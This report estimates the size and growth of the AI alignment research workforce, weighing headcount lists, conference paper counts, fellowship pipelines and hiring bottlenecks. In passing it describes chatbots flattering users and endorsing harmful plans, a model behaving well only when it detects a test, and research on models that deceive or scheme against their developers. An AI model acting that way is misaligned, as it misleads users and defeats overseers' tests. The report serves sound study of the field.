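# The size of the alignment research workforce and the effects of a sudden government-backed influx

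## What alignment research is and who employs the people who do it

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including as the systems become more capable. Perhaps several hundred to a few thousand people worldwide do it full time, depending on who is counted. Much of the work now concerns large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and agents, which are language models that can run code, use the web and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

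A typical alignment project might study sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. One likely cause is a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well on that prediction. People tend to like agreement, so the method can reward agreement where the developer wanted accuracy.

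To study sycophancy, a researcher might write a few hundred factual questions in two versions, one neutral and one in which the user first states a wrong answer, and count how often the model's answer changes. She might then retrain the model on examples in which a polite correction earns the higher score, and count again. She then has the harder task of testing the model on kinds of conversation that the retraining didn't cover, because it may now contradict everybody, or it may correct users on trivia but still tell someone in a mental-health crisis that a dangerous plan is a good one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes measuring and preventing sycophancy among its priorities, and records cases in which chatbots supported vulnerable people in harmful beliefs and plans. Casper, Mindermann and Galeev wrote it with more than a hundred contributors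 from 13 countries.

Researchers do not fully agree on what "alignment" covers. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) discusses several meanings, including one on which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks users give it. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shapes models, uses a stricter definition, often called intent alignment, which requires the system to be trying to do what a human wants. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass an inspection of its behaviour but fail to meet the stricter definition. The choice of definition affects any headcount, because on the looser one nearly everyone who makes a commercial chatbot more dependable is doing alignment research.

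AI safety is the wider field of reducing serious harm from AI, and it includes misuse, security, evaluation and policy as well as alignment. An engineer who tries to stop criminals from using a model to break into a hospital's computers does safety work, but her problem is nearly the reverse of the sycophancy researcher's, because the harm comes from a model doing what its user wants. People in the field also distinguish technical work, meaning research on AI systems themselves, from non-technical work, meaning policy, governance and advocacy. Drafting a law on reporting AI accidents, for example, is non-technical safety work. The Singapore document excludes policy research but still covers topics well outside alignment, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

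These boundaries are unclear, and many people work on both sides of them, so counts of the field often use full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so two professors who each spend half their time on alignment count as one FTE.

### How the field grew

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that people should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the modern concern back at least that far, and *You Are What You Eat* traces it to Alan Turing in 1948. Hardly anyone worked on the problem for a living until the 2000s, and then only a handful did, mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, founded in 2005. They wrote philosophy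 and mathematics because no AI system was yet capable enough to experiment on.

Companies and universities entered the field in the 2010s. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015, and both later built safety teams. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to general readers in 2014. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

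The field grew faster from about 2020, when language models became good enough to study directly. Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) were founded in 2021, and the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research in 2023. Companies also began using RLHF, which safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had helped develop, to make chatbots usable, and alignment became largely an engineering problem tied to commercial products.

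Governments were the last to start employing alignment researchers. Britain and the United States each set up an institute in 2023, and the European Union's AI Office followed in 2024. Japan and South Korea also have institutes. By the end of 2024, one of the field's two oldest employers, the Future of Humanity Institute, had closed, and the other, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had largely given up research for advocacy.

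### What the employers offer

A researcher at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI can work on the company's models before their release and see how it trains them. Even the founders of Resolution, a non-profit that competes with these companies for staff, list model access, security and visibility into training among the things they would have gained by joining one. The companies also pay best, mainly because they can offer shares on top of salary.

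Company safety teams ask for a lot of engineering skill. In 2024, staff at MATS, a training programme for newcomers to the field, interviewed 31 senior researchers, funders and heads of organisations. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues, reported that company safety teams had a long backlog of experiments and chiefly wanted experienced people who could design and run them without much help. It also suggested that many developers would be overwhelmed by the size of these teams' codebases.

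How freely company researchers can publish and speak is harder to establish. The companies publish a good deal of safety research, but they decide what to release. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, claims that companies discourage current employees from talking publicly about existential risk, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission. Mowshowitz is a critic of the companies, and his claim concerns employees' personal opinions rather than their papers.

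Resolution's founders complain instead that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all experimental. They have an obvious interest in saying so. But when OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant for outside researchers in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, one reason it gave was to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading companies.

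Non-profits offer researchers independence from a company's priorities, but not necessarily much choice of topic, because many are tiny and the MATS interviews suggest that a typical small one exists to pursue its founder's idea. They are also usually short of money. The main exception so far is Resolution, which started in June 2026. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), it announced a grant in July from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive called it the funder's biggest yet for technical AI safety.

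According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is firm and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution will pay well above what non-profits and universities normally offer, but less than people can earn from company shares. The grant covers computing for small and medium experiments, but not large training runs. Resolution plans to publish its results by default, after checking whether they could help someone do harm. Access to the newest models remains a problem, because the companies may be unwilling or unable to share them with an outside group that has not invested heavily in security.

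A university post gives the widest choice of subject and the fewest restrictions on publishing, but it comes with academic pay and usually far less computing power than a company has. It also shapes the work. In the interviews, academics put more weight than company staff did on connecting today's language models to older ideas about artificial intelligence. Some people decide a university post is no longer worth it, as Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, did when he gave up a tenured position in pure mathematics for alignment research. Universities also matter to the field because they award the PhDs.

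State institutes fall somewhere between a company and a university. Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, advertises over 100 technical staff, substantial computing resources and priority access to top models. Only some of these staff do alignment research. The institute also tests models for dangers to national security and advises policymakers, and researchers there have to accept the government's priorities. Senior people are also hard to keep. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, founded Resolution with members of his alignment team and of Timaeus, a research non-profit.

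The remaining group is independent researchers, who live on grants. They have no formal boss, but their funders have views about what they should work on. Funders in the MATS interviews said that they had plenty of talented applicants but would rather see contributions to a few established lines of research than many new ones.

Grants also blur the classification, because most recipients of some programmes already have an employer. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a grant scheme called the Alignment Project. Its call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, invites people who are only beginning to explore the subject and lists academic institutions and non-profits among those eligible. The institute chose 60 projects, in fields including economics and cognitive science. One belongs to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is trying to build an AI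 system that is safe by design. A state can therefore fund alignment research without employing the researchers.

### The way in

Newcomers often start with a course. AI Safety Fundamentals consists of readings and discussion groups, while ARENA is more ambitious and teaches the programming. Neither should need much help from the field's leading people, since the material is fixed and a competent instructor can teach it.

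The next step is commonly a fellowship, a funded programme of a few months in which newcomers do research under a mentor. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists the paid or free programmes open to outsiders and reports that most require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), among the best documented, offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing and meals, for its summer 2026 round.

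Applicants to MATS apply to particular mentors, much as they would to PhD supervisors, and go through several rounds that can include coding tests, trial tasks and interviews. Those who get in work full time for 10 to 12 weeks. MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme description says they can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus written messages in between. Fellows at ARC often get two or three hours. In the Anthropic group, mentors pitch projects at the start, fellows spend about a week trying some out, and whoever pitched a project then supervises it and makes the main decisions. A research manager, who need not be an expert in the subject, helps plan projects and get stuck ones moving.

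After the main programme, fellows can apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding. About three quarters continue, according to MATS (2026), and the programme decides based on the mentor's endorsement and an anonymous review of the fellow's work. Fellows then take a job, start a PhD or, in a minority of cases, found a new organisation. MATS counts 527 alumni and says that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. These are the programme's own figures, and they don't measure how many of the same people would have entered the field without it.

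A senior researcher can set a research direction and supervise others without needing a supervisor. Nearly every step after the course requires senior researchers. They choose among applicants (some MATS mentors interview more than a tenth of theirs), narrow a vague interest to a twelve-week project, notice when a result is an artefact of the code, and decide whether to vouch for the fellow afterwards. PhD students need the same help from a professor for years, and junior employees need it from a team leader.

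Along the way, newcomers are meant to develop research taste, the ability to choose promising problems and scope them well without guidance. Nanda (2025) argues in *My Research Process* that taste is not innate and that people can learn it through practice, feedback and mentorship. It is slow to learn because a beginner may need months to find out whether a project was worth doing, compared with minutes to find out whether a program runs. A mentor who has seen similar projects fail can shorten the wait.

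The ten-week MATS fellowship is too short to teach most people the skills they need to contribute meaningfully to alignment research. Yams and colleagues wrote that developing those skills usually takes years, and that MATS therefore depends heavily on choosing applicants who already have most of them.

### A sudden increase on public money

In this report, a sudden government-backed influx means that a government pays for enough new alignment researchers, as employees, grantees or contractors, to at least double the field within a year or two. No government appears to have done this as of late 2026, so any account of the effects is an inference.

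Politicians are debating public money for AI safety, but mostly for purposes other than employing alignment researchers. After the US elections of November 2026, Wiblin urged Congress in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* to properly fund the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He wanted it funded as the agency likely to handle AI regulation, not as a large employer of alignment researchers.

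*How much technical talent is there?* (2026), a study of IT consulting firms, makes a more direct case for rapid expansion. It starts from the claim that access to technical talent is the bottleneck for safety and alignment work, and argues that funders could add capacity quickly if they could find the right fraction of the consultants and direct them to alignment tasks. Many of those consultants could presumably write useful code within weeks, but someone would still have to decide what the code was for and judge the results. The people who can do that took years to learn how.

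## How many people do alignment research

No published headcount seems to cover alignment researchers alone. The available estimates are for AI safety and range from about 600 people doing technical research at specialist organisations to a few thousand working on major AI risks in any role. Most of the gap comes from differences in whom the estimates include, which also affect how fast the field appears to be growing.

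### A count by organisation

The most detailed public headcount, from September 2025, is an estimate of about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work, or 1,100 in total. Its compiler's estimates for 2022 were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

The compiler looked for organisations that work on AI safety, using ordinary web searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool from Google, and then visited their websites. The compiler guessed how many people at each organisation did safety work, based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and recent publications.

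The technical list has 70 entries, and more than half of them have five FTEs or fewer. Some are single professors with their students, and a few are individuals. The largest entry is Britain's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs. The total is 620 FTEs, excluding organisations that have closed. The non-technical list has 45 entries and 489 FTEs, including 50 at the European AI Office and 40 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

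Even the figure of 620 FTEs is too broad a count of alignment researchers. About 100 of them are at three groups that mainly test models: the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. Roughly another 100 are at organisations that mainly train or host other researchers, such as MATS. About 26 more are at AI security firms or at Epoch AI, which forecasts AI progress. Excluding these groups leaves about 400. This estimate is rough because some of the testing is clearly alignment research (Apollo Research, for example, studies whether models deceive their developers), while some of the remaining 400 work on jailbreaks and other kinds of misuse.

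### What the list gets wrong

The list contains at least one mistake. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, appears twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. The compiler accepted the correction, which lowers the total by 10 or 40 depending on which row is right. In another version of the count, the active total is 604.

Other entries look too low. The list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley 10 FTEs, but a member of the centre said it had about 18 technical FTEs. If errors of this size were common, the total could be off by several hundred, though some would presumably cancel out.

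The list gives Anthropic 40 full-time equivalents, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. The compiler estimated these numbers from the companies' research agendas and publications, and counted only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Several readers found the numbers surprisingly small, and one thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people.

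A count from a Bloomberg column also suggests that these figures are too small. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted roughly 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, more than ten times the list's figure for the company, and only two or three were at xAI.

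Replacing the list's 85 FTEs for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with Olson's 373 would raise the technical total from 620 to about 910, but that is probably too large a correction. Mentat points out that Olson's count does not define safety, and a company's safety staff can include people who build content filters or investigate abusive accounts, which few people would call alignment research. The companies also hired between September 2025 and March 2026, so part of the difference may be real growth.

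Fellows are another likely omission. The list gives MATS 20 FTEs, presumably its staff and not its fellows. One estimate has 2,000 to 2,500 people completing AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If each works full time for three months, they add up to 500 to 625 FTEs, nearly as many as the whole technical list. Some of these fellowships are part time or concern policy, so the real figure is lower. Whether to include fellows depends on the purpose of the count, since they do research but also take up their supervisors' time.

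The most serious objection came from the same member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, who argued that the total counts everyone at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Much safety work happens elsewhere, especially in universities, and some of the people who do it work on nothing else. The critic also noted that several Chinese groups were missing, including some with "AI safety" in their names. (The technical list has one Chinese entry, a research group at Peking University.) Some staff at safety organisations don't work on safety, which inflates the total, but the critic expected the undercounting to be larger.

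The compiler agreed, and described the staff of these organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. The compiler gave the example of a language model researcher who divides her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. The list leaves her out, even though she does some alignment research every week. The compiler suggested adding an "other" category for such people, which would help, but somebody would still have to guess its size.

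The non-technical list, by contrast, counts too many people. It gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, where a staff member estimated that perhaps a quarter of the work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. Readers had made similar complaints in 2022. One went through that year's non-technical estimate of 93 people and thought about 55 would be more accurate, mainly because several of the institutes had few researchers working on AI safety.

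### How fast the field is growing

An exponential curve fitted to the technical list gives growth of 21% a year from 2010 to 2025. At that rate, the number of FTEs doubles every 3.6 years; doubling in two years would require growth of 41% a year. Extrapolating 15 months from 620 FTEs at 21% a year gives about 790 at the end of 2026. Nobody appears to have updated the count of 620.

The 21% annual growth estimate is probably too low. The compiler drew the curve by assuming that every organisation had its present number of safety staff from the day it opened. The curve therefore includes 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, its first year, when it almost certainly had far fewer. Overstating the early numbers understates the growth that followed. A reader who was in the field in 2015 recalled at most 30 people doing comparable research then, while the curve shows about 50, and the compiler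 agreed that 50 was too high. Growth from 30 people to 620 in ten years would be 35% a year, doubling every 2.3 years.

The technical headcount grew from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, or 26% a year. At that rate, there would be about 830 technical FTEs by the end of 2026. But the 2025 list includes organisations that the compiler had missed in 2022, so part of the increase comes from better searching. The 2022 figure is also uncertain, because other estimates of the technical field that year were between 100 and 200.

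One reader noticed that the 2025 count had also raised the estimates for past years, and suggested that the true number for September 2025 might be 50% to 100% higher than the current estimate, or between 930 and 1,240. This is somewhat plausible because new organisations take time to become visible to outsiders. But some of the upward revision came from the new assumption about early staffing rather than from newly discovered researchers, which weakens the argument.

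Estimates of the non-technical workforce rose from 100 to 500 in three years, but that rise is an unreliable measure of growth. The trend that the compiler fitted to the non-technical organisations implies growth of about 30% a year, which would have turned 100 into about 220. The rest of the increase probably comes from a longer list of organisations. The field did grow, however, since the compiler found 45 researchers on Google Scholar who listed AI governance as a subject in 2022 and more than 300 by 2025.

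The number of technical organisations grew 24% a year, slightly faster than their staff. The number of new organisations is a poor measure of how many new researchers there are, because people move between organisations, as Resolution's founders did.

### The larger estimate

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, puts the number much higher. It estimates in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* that a few thousand people now work on major AI risks, and repeats the figure in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*.

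Both articles start from the same total of 1,100, so their estimate of a few thousand is not an independent count. They call 1,100 a likely undercount because it covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. They raise the total without showing how many people they added or where those people work. The reasoning is sensible, but it would support 1,500 about as well as 4,000.

The category is also broader than alignment. 80,000 Hours says that not everyone in its total focuses on AI systems that might seek power, the danger closest to alignment. The total would also include people who work on biological weapons or the concentration of political power, as long as AI is central to the problem.

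Earlier estimates from the same organisation were more explicit about their uncertainty. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised its figure from 300 to 400 FTEs and gave a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of the 400 did technical research. The current "few thousand" covers a wider group of people than Hilton's 400, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that the field grew about tenfold in a few years.

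80,000 Hours uses its number mainly to argue that too few people work on the problem, which doesn't require a precise figure. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, so the comparison with the alignment field holds at either end of the range. The uncertainty matters much more for planning, because a programme that paid for 800 new researchers would double a field of 800 but add only a quarter to a field of 3,200.

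There is also no good headcount of the people who make AI more capable, which would be a useful comparison. According to Mentat, the four companies in Olson's column have more than 11,000 employees, of whom the 373 safety staff she reports are about 3.4%. The rest include lawyers and salespeople as well as engineers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development between January 2010 and February 2026. This measures hiring demand over sixteen years, and many of the jobs would have involved adapting existing models for ordinary businesses.

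### Counting papers instead

Conference papers can help find researchers whom a list of organisations misses. One classification covers the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, under AI safety.

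The number of safety papers accepted each year rose from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025, and had already reached 999 in 2026 with NeurIPS still to come. Part of the increase came from the conferences growing, but safety papers' share of accepted papers also rose from 0.3% to 8.3%.

A second classification gives higher totals. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) mainly examines how rarely AI safety research deals with harm to Black communities, which required counting safety papers. It covered ten conferences, adding meetings on language processing and AI ethics, and found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025.

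| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Safety papers at ten conferences (Silva) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |

The two counts nearly agree when expressed as shares of the papers examined. The totals differ mostly because Silva covered more conferences, with 20,160 papers for 2025 compared with 12,249 in the other classification. The agreement is weaker evidence that the counts are accurate because the methods were similar. Both used DeepSeek language models to read titles and abstracts, and both defined safety in similar ways.

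Silva did more to check the labels. A first pass kept any paper that might belong to safety, 3,172 in all. A second pass, with longer instructions, removed those in which safety was only a side issue and left 2,182. When a model from another developer repeated the first pass on a sample, the two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper for either the safety or the ethics category. They agreed 85% of the time on which papers to confirm in the second pass. The uncertain cases are therefore mostly papers that mention safety but aren't mainly about it.

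Definitions affect the count more when they disagree about what safety includes. Silva would classify a paper on making a vision system harder to fool with stickers on road signs as reliability, because the system does one narrow job, but would classify similar work on a chatbot as safety. Roytburg and Miller, who classified papers from many of the same conferences, used an older, broader definition that counts any robustness work as safety. Silva matched 1,882 of their safety papers and found that the first pass had placed only 27% in safety. Nearly all the rest were split between reliability and general machine learning, with a small share in ethics.

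In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) used a keyword search and counted even more safety papers, over 2,000 in 2025, or about 12% of all papers at the conferences they searched. Their framework for AI safety includes hate speech and factual errors as well as weapons and cybercrime. A keyword search also can't easily distinguish a paper about a problem from one that mentions it in passing. Their share is about twice Silva's, even though both samples include the main machine-learning conferences.

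The growth rate depends even more than the total on which papers are counted. Chalkidis and Søgaard found about 600 safety papers in 2022, so by their definition the number slightly more than tripled in three years. In the classification of three conferences, it rose about fifteenfold over the same period, from 48 to 744. Work on hate speech and factual errors was already common in 2022, while research on aligning large language models was just beginning to appear at the conferences.

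### What the papers are about

Alignment research is only part of any of these totals. In the classification of three conferences the largest topics from 2019 to 2026 were:

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training (changing a model's behaviour by further training) | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to cause errors) | 298 |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | 286 |
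| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check) | 164 |

The other 267 papers cover smaller topics. They include 34 on scheming and deception by models and 9 on control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm.

About 1,400 papers, or 60% of the total, are about alignment if that includes interpretability, alignment training, scalable oversight and the smaller topics closest to them. Grouping Silva's topics the same way gives 62%. Most of the remaining papers are about attacks on models and defences against them, which usually means stopping users from getting something harmful. The boundary is debatable, especially for interpretability, because many interpretability papers study how models work without addressing a particular safety problem. Still, it seems reasonable to assume, as a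 rule of thumb, that somewhat more than half of technical safety papers are about alignment.

Silva stresses how little of the literature deals with the catastrophes that people in AI safety most often warn about. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk account for only 28 of the 2,182 papers. This may be partly because specialist groups often release their work as online reports, workshop papers or blog posts, which none of the conference counts include. Redwood Research, for instance, has 10 FTEs on the organisation list and specialises in control, yet only 9 papers on control from anyone appear in eight years of the three conferences.

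### Who writes them

The classification of papers from three conferences also tests the complaint that a list of organisations misses most of the field. It searched the papers for the names of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and used a language model to check whether each name was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or just a mention. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text could be retrieved, 150 had a known organisation or funder behind them, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019.

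About 84% of the safety papers in 2026 had no detected connection with the specialist field. The search's makers estimate that it missed perhaps 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would change the result very little. Between 2019 and 2026, the number of papers connected with the specialist field increased 30-fold, while the number with no detected connection rose from 4 to 804.

This fits what the compiler of the organisation list had suspected. About a year and a half after the 2022 count, Vaipan, an Effective Altruism Forum user, asked for an updated number. The compiler replied that safety work in universities had probably grown faster than the new specialist organisations, and that the true total could be much higher.

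This doesn't mean the field is six times as large as the list suggests, because a paper usually has several authors, and many of them spend most of their time on something else. A doctoral student might write one paper on jailbreaks and two on making models run faster, and a professor might co-write papers in five different areas. Some authors have probably also started to describe their existing research as safety because the subject has become popular. Specialists publish much of their work outside conferences, so their share of all safety research must be higher than their share of these papers.

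The papers show that many people outside the specialist organisations can get safety research through peer review. Their number in FTEs is unknown, because finding out would require a survey of how authors divide their time, and none of these studies included one.

### Narrow, middle and wide definitions

A reasonable guess is that about 1,000 FTEs worldwide are doing alignment research, in the sense used here, in late 2026. Listed organisations had about 400 in 2025. Adding perhaps 200 for the apparent undercount at companies, and then a year's growth, gives about 760. The remaining 240 or so is an allowance for university researchers whom the list misses and for some of the fellows. The true total could easily be 500 or 2,000, and the allowance for universities is the weakest part of the estimate.

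| Definition | Who counts | Number it supports | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | People doing alignment research at listed safety organisations | About 400 FTEs in September 2025 | Leaves out most university researchers and probably many at companies |
| Middle | Everyone doing technical AI safety work at those organisations | About 600 FTEs in September 2025, or about 790 by the end of 2026 at 21% growth a year | Includes testing, security and training staff, but still leaves out people elsewhere |
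| Wide | Everyone working on major AI risks, in technical or non-technical roles | 1,100 FTEs on the two lists, or a few thousand people according to 80,000 Hours | Much of the work isn't alignment, and nobody has counted the people added to the 1,100 |

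## What holds back growth

A field's bottleneck at a given time is the input that would raise useful output most if one unit of it were added and everything else stayed the same. Suppose a non-profit has six researchers but can afford the computing for only four experiments at once. A seventh researcher would mostly wait for a turn, while a little more computing would allow a fifth experiment. Once there is enough computing for all six, the bottleneck moves elsewhere, perhaps to the time the director has to check results.

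A fair comparison of the constraints on growth uses roughly equal spending on each, such as $200,000 on salaries and $200,000 on computing. The constraints can also differ between one employer and the whole field. When a state institute hires a senior researcher from a non-profit, it eases its own shortage and creates one at the non-profit.

Nobody appears to have run this test on alignment research. Most of the evidence comes from employers and funders saying what they lack, and many of them have a stake in the answer. For example, one funder recruiting grantmakers says the field lacks grantmakers, and people who train organisers say it lacks organisers.

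### Why employers turn good applicants away

Employers in AI safety often say they are short of talent, yet they reject many people with excellent credentials. Both can be true. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (2018) argues that a shortage is usually of particular skills that few people have, so most applicants lack them too. Typical employers accept 1% to 10% of applicants, so even one that accepted three times the usual share would reject at least 70%.

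Frustrated applicants raised the question again in February 2026, in a forum thread titled *80,000 Hours says we need more people*. The manager of 80,000 Hours' job board replied that many applicants with great credentials don't know the field well enough for the open roles, and that organisations often can't manage more staff. The applicant who had started the thread called this ordinary selectiveness, arguing that an employer with 300 good candidates picks whoever needs the least training. The applicant added that technology companies hired and trained imperfect candidates during the pandemic because they urgently needed staff, and that if the field is short of managers, funders should pay for more managers and more training.

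Growth seems to be held back more by a shortage of people who can train newcomers than by a shortage of applicants. A newcomer who needs six months of training takes up the time of someone who could otherwise be doing research, and that person may be much harder to find than the newcomer. Another thousand applicants of the usual kind would probably lead to nearly a thousand more rejections.

There is some evidence that suitable applicants are scarcer than the rejections suggest. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reviewed about three years of posts on hiring and reported that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. This may be because few applicants are good enough, or because programmes with thousands of applications spend too little time on each and miss good ones. Zurek considers the second a real risk.

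### What employers told MATS

MATS has twice interviewed people across the field about whom they want to hire. For the first study, in early 2024, yams and colleagues sorted researchers into three types. Iterators design and run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Connectors create research agendas by linking theory to experiments. Amplifiers understand the research but are most useful as managers and organisers.

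| | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 31 | 23 |
| Interviewees | Senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts | Hiring managers, research leads and funders, including many founders and team leads |
| Iterators (execute) | First choice of companies, small non-profits and academics | Still the first choice, though employers expected AI to take over much of the work |
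| Connectors (originate) | Little demand, except for people with a strong record | Most technical organisations expected their value to rise within two years |
| Amplifiers (organise) | First choice of non-profits with 10 to 30 staff | Growing demand, especially in governance and policy |

In 2024, MATS received many applications from aspiring Connectors, but hardly anyone wanted to hire them. One interviewee said the organisation could use another person with big ideas only if the ideas were really good.

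By late 2025 the main complaint was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. MATS reported that each senior person could mentor only a few juniors before quality fell, even where there was money to hire more. Employers therefore looked for people who needed almost no supervision, and relied on recommendations from trusted colleagues.

AI had made this worse. Experienced engineers noticed and corrected badly designed code from AI systems, while juniors often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite. Organisations expected to want fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years.

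MATS describes the second study as a set of impressions and does not say how many interviewees held each view. MATS also chose which organisations to include, and it has an interest in the findings. The report calls fellowships crucial to hiring and ends by inviting donations to a programme that runs them. The reported shortage of supervisors is more believable than the claim about fellowships, because it is awkward for an organisation that trains junior researchers.

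The forecasts deserve less weight. The interviewees' predictions in 2024 conflicted with one another. John Teichman, who conducted all 23 interviews for the second report, told a reader that nobody had formally checked how well the first had held up. His impression was that the three types were still useful but that companies increasingly wanted a mix of Connector and Iterator.

### Money and paid posts

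Money is the bottleneck for many small non-profits. Yams and colleagues found this among technical organisations with fewer than ten staff, whose founders usually had enough organisational skill between them.

The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, reports a different problem, a shortage of grantmakers. Its recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) put its expected AI grants for 2026 at around $1 billion, covering much more than alignment research. The post estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in the first year, and that without that person the money would usually sit in an account for another year. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also warns that new money could take years to spend, but Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and Coefficient Giving's staff contributed to the article.

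One commenter on the recruiting post doubted this account and named five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could use another $10 million. The post's author replied that such groups might be looking for other donors, that the extra spending might achieve too little to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, or that Coefficient Giving's staff might not have had time to look. Only the last explanation involves a shortage of grantmakers. The commenter also cited the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which appoints temporary grantmakers who decide within a month or two. Coefficient Giving is slower partly because its staff also plan new organisations and search for people to run them.

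An extra $200,000 would probably pay for more research at a small non-profit, but might go unspent for a year at a large funder. A government that wanted to give grants would also need people to judge the applications.

Some larger organisations are limited by their number of paid posts. The 2025 interviews found well-established organisations that clearly had the capacity to take on more people but couldn't because of internal limits on headcount. But where nobody has time to supervise, an extra post may stay empty, or whoever fills it may learn slowly.

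### The 2023 case for more organisations

Marius Hobbhahn, who had just started Apollo Research, argued in 2023 that the field was wasting talent because existing organisations grew too slowly to employ it. He guessed that there were twice as many suitable people as places if he counted those who could contribute within a month of starting, and 20 times as many if he counted those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He had no solid method for either figure, and relied on his own hiring round and on good people he had seen other organisations reject.

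He proposed starting more organisations. He suggested that funders give groups of up to five fairly junior researchers between $100,000 and $300,000 per person for a year, to cover salaries, computing and an office. He thought little would be lost if a group failed, because most of these people would otherwise not be working on the problem.

Hobbhahn accepted that mentorship was a huge bottleneck, but expected new organisations to help ease it. He thought some fairly junior people already had management experience or good research instincts, and others would learn to mentor by doing it. New groups could spend their first year replicating or extending other people's work while developing their own ideas.

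The field has since gained many people and a great deal of money, but employers still told MATS in late 2025 that supervisors were scarce. New organisations may well have trained some supervisors, but demand seems to have grown at least as fast as supply. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that existing lines of research, such as control and scalable oversight, could absorb many more people. Newcomers who join an existing agenda don't have to invent their own, but they still need someone to tell them whether their results are real.

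### Senior researchers

The 2024 interviews began as a check on the common claim that a lack of research leaders was the main thing holding AI safety back. Yams and colleagues found the claim only partly true, since it applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there the ability to manage people often mattered more than deep insight. Like the later MATS study, Zurek's review found that senior researchers are scarce, but it draws heavily on MATS, so it adds little independent support.

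In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve the way a weak model teaches a stronger one. A method scored 0 if the stronger model did no better than its teacher, and 1 if the stronger model reached its best possible performance. Two human researchers spent seven days adapting earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, and their work cost about $18,000.

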